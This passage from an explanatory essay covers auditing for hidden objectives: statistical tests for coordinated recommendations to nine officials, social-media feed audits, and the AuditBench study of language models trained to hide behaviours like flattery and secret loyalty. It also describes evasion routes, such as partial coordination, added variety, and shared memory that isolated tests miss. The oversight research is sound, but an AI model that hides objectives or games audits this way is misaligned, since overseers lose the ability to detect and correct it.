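The probability that this happens for five unsafe products in a row is 0.39⁵, or about 0.009. So if the first five unsafe products each have exactly one official's approval, the officials can reject independence with less than a 1 percent risk of a false alarm. A designer who uses the one-at-a-time scheme always fails this test. Since 90 percent of products are unsafe, it takes only five or six products on average. (This calculation and those that follow are elementary probability worked for this example, not results from a published audit.)

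The test takes much longer when fewer officials take part. Two officials who compare notes can only check whether they ever both hear "license" for the same unsafe product. This happens for one unsafe product in 81 under independent signals and never under the one-at-a-time scheme. The table shows how many unsafe products are needed to bring the risk of a false alarm below 1 percent.

| Records compared | To detect one at a time | To detect all or none |
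|---|---|---|
| 1 official | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 officials | 371 | 21 |
| 4 officials | 71 | 10 |
| 9 officials | 5 | 5 |

Two officials can notice all-or-none signals more easily because they always get the same recommendation, whereas independent signals would differ for about one unsafe product in five.

The 1 percent figure is the chance that an adviser with independent signals fails the test, not the chance that an adviser who fails is innocent. Suppose one adviser in 100 coordinates its recommendations and the other 99 don't. The test flags that adviser and, on average, 0.9 of the others, so nearly half of the flags are false. Using ten products in a row instead of five would reduce the expected number of false flags to less than 0.01.

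The officials must also choose the rounds in advance. Someone who searches a record of 1,000 unsafe products for a run of five will find about five such runs by chance.

A designer can make coordination harder to detect by coordinating only some of the time. Suppose it uses the one-at-a-time scheme for a fifth of unsafe products and independent signals for the rest. Exactly one official then hears "license" for 51 percent of unsafe products instead of 39 percent. By the usual normal approximation, the officials need about 210 unsafe products for a 90 percent chance of detecting this at the same 1 percent risk of a false alarm. If the designer coordinates for only one unsafe product in 20, they need about 3,400, but the designer also gains less, because the share of unsafe products that reach the market rises only from 65 percent to 67 percent.

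### What the test needs

The test requires shared records, known states and a stated baseline, and an auditor may lack any of them.

If the officials compare recommendations before they decide, the scheme may no longer be obedient. They can avoid this by giving their records to an auditor who reports only after the decisions. Confidentiality rules or competition between clients may still prevent them from sharing the records.

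The auditor needs to know the states because honest advice is correlated too. An adviser who told the truth would tell all nine officials to license every safe product and reject every unsafe one, so their recommendations would always match because they follow the same fact. Comparing products in the same state removes this effect, but only if the recorded state includes everything the adviser legitimately takes into account. If the adviser also knows which factory made each product and the auditor doesn't, ordinary differences between factories can look like coordination. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) makes the related point that receivers who learn a scheme from experience have to learn how states and signals occur together, which is harder than learning how often each signal occurs.

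What counts as suspicious depends on the adviser's stated objective. Coordination is not evidence of a hidden objective if the adviser has said that it wants at least one licence per product. If it claims only to maximise the total number of licences, the test can't show that this is false, because all three schemes maximise that total. Clients should therefore ask for a particular scheme, or a fixed rule for breaking ties, before the record begins.

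### The limits of detection

Even a perfect record may be consistent with several objectives. The one-at-a-time scheme is optimal both for a designer who needs a single licence and for one who values each further licence half as much as the last. An auditor may need only five unsafe products to establish that the designer coordinates, but could not tell these two designers apart with any number of them. As with the judge, the auditor would need to see how the scheme changes when the officials' payoffs change.

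Detecting any departure from the stated baseline can be far harder than detecting a pattern specified in advance. Suppose the baseline is a fair coin toss for each of n receivers, which makes all 2ⁿ sets of recommendations equally likely. If the auditor assumes nothing about how the designer might depart from this baseline, the test needs on the order of √(2ⁿ) rounds, by a result on uniform distributions that Canonne and colleagues discuss. That is about 23 rounds for nine receivers, 33,000 for 30, and 10¹⁵ for 100. Checking every pair of receivers takes much less work, since 100 receivers form only 4,950 pairs, but it can miss a pattern that exists only in larger groups. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are patterns that no test can detect in a reasonable time.

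An auditor can avoid exponential work by starting from a list of objectives a designer might plausibly have. For each one, the auditor calculates the payoff the designer would have received in each round, averages it over the record, and compares that average with the baseline's. For the objective "at least one licence", the average over unsafe products is 0.65 under independent signals and 1 under the one-at-a-time scheme. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,440 unsafe products are enough to estimate the averages for 1,000 candidate objectives simultaneously to within 0.05, with 99 percent confidence.

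This approach detects a hidden objective through the designer's gain. If a scheme serves that objective much better than the baseline does, it must produce a higher average for it, however complicated the scheme is and however much computing went into it. The auditor doesn't have to understand the scheme, but the list of candidate objectives has to include the true one or something close to it. A high score is only a lead, because scores for related objectives tend to rise together and the auditor may identify the wrong one.

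### Audits of what platforms show their users

Regulators face a similar problem with social media companies, which choose what each user sees and don't publish their algorithms. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) proposes an audit for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two kinds of user". For example, the medical articles a user sees about COVID-19 should not depend on whether the user leans left or right. The auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in this respect, runs the algorithm for both and compares the two feeds. The auditor doesn't need personal data or knowledge of how the algorithm works.

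The comparison is a statistical test. The auditor assumes that each feed is a random sample from a distribution with unknown parameters and estimates these parameters from the posts. In the simplest case there is one parameter, the share of posts that favour vaccination. With m posts per feed and estimated shares p and p′, the platform fails if

(p − p′)² / (p(1 − p)) ≥ (2/m) × 3.84,

where 3.84 is the standard cut-off for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With 100 posts per feed, the right side is 0.077. Shares of 60 and 45 percent give 0.094 and fail, while shares of 60 and 50 percent give 0.042 and pass.

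Cen and Shah connect this test to users' decisions. Under certain conditions, the auditor's estimate corresponds to the belief of the most gullible user possible, whose decisions depend entirely on the feed. If even this user's decisions would not reveal which feed they had seen, the difference between the feeds should matter little to anyone else. The main guarantee holds only as feeds become long.

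The audit checks for unequal treatment, but a designer can pursue a hidden objective without treating receivers unequally. All three of the designer's schemes for the nine officials would pass, because any two officials hear "license" equally often. Cen and Shah deliberately leave the platform's objective unspecified, and they prove that in some cases a platform can comply without giving up any of its payoff. Suppose its profit depends on the average slant of a feed but not on how varied the posts are. Adding variety makes two feeds harder to tell apart, so the platform can keep the slant it wants and still pass. Cen and Shah consider this an advantage because regulation then encourages diverse content. But someone looking for a hidden objective may learn nothing from a pass about what the platform is maximising.

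Later work extends the comparison. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) tests whether filtering leads pairs of real or hypothetical users to significantly different beliefs and actions. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) compares each feed with a baseline, the content that the user would see without filtering, such as posts in chronological order. This supplies the stated baseline that the pooled test needs. An auditor could combine the two ideas by comparing a whole group's feeds with its baseline feeds and counting how often particular combinations of users see the same message.

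### Audits of language models with hidden behaviours

If the adviser is a language model, an auditor can question it as well as study its signals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and hide it. The behaviours include flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country. For the main set, they trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B on either conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it, then used one of two further methods to train it not to confess.

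The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and changes to the model's internal activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
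| Chat, and summaries of conversations from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The best tools use a second model to generate many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the idea of having the model write the user's messages to Marks and colleagues (2025), who worked on a model trained with a hidden objective.

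The success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Audits using the text-continuation helper succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, but the helper's advantage over ordinary chat was much smaller on models trained on conversations. Nobody knows which kind an adviser with a naturally acquired objective would resemble. Some behaviours were easy to find because they appeared in ordinary answers. A tool that produced useful evidence did not always help, because the auditor sometimes used it too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

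A stronger auditor might do better than these rates, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But the rates are also generous, because the auditor gets ten guesses. And since every model in the benchmark has a hidden objective, the results don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none.

The audits also examine one model at a time through its own answers. A single conversation can reveal a preference for flattery or a secret loyalty, but not the one-at-a-time scheme. An auditor who posed as one official and asked about many unsafe products would be told "license" for one in nine, the same rate as under independent signals. To find the coordination, the auditor would have to pose as all nine officials, ask about the same product each time and compare the answers.

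Comparing recommendations across test conversations can reveal coordination only if the test reproduces whatever connects the conversations in real use. Separate copies of a model can't take turns unless they share something, such as a memory, a list of clients or a common source of random numbers. If the auditor tests isolated copies, their recommendations may therefore look independent. The coordination may also come from a separate program that decides which client gets which message, in which case questioning the language model would not reveal it. The auditor should therefore test the complete system and pool the signals that real clients received.
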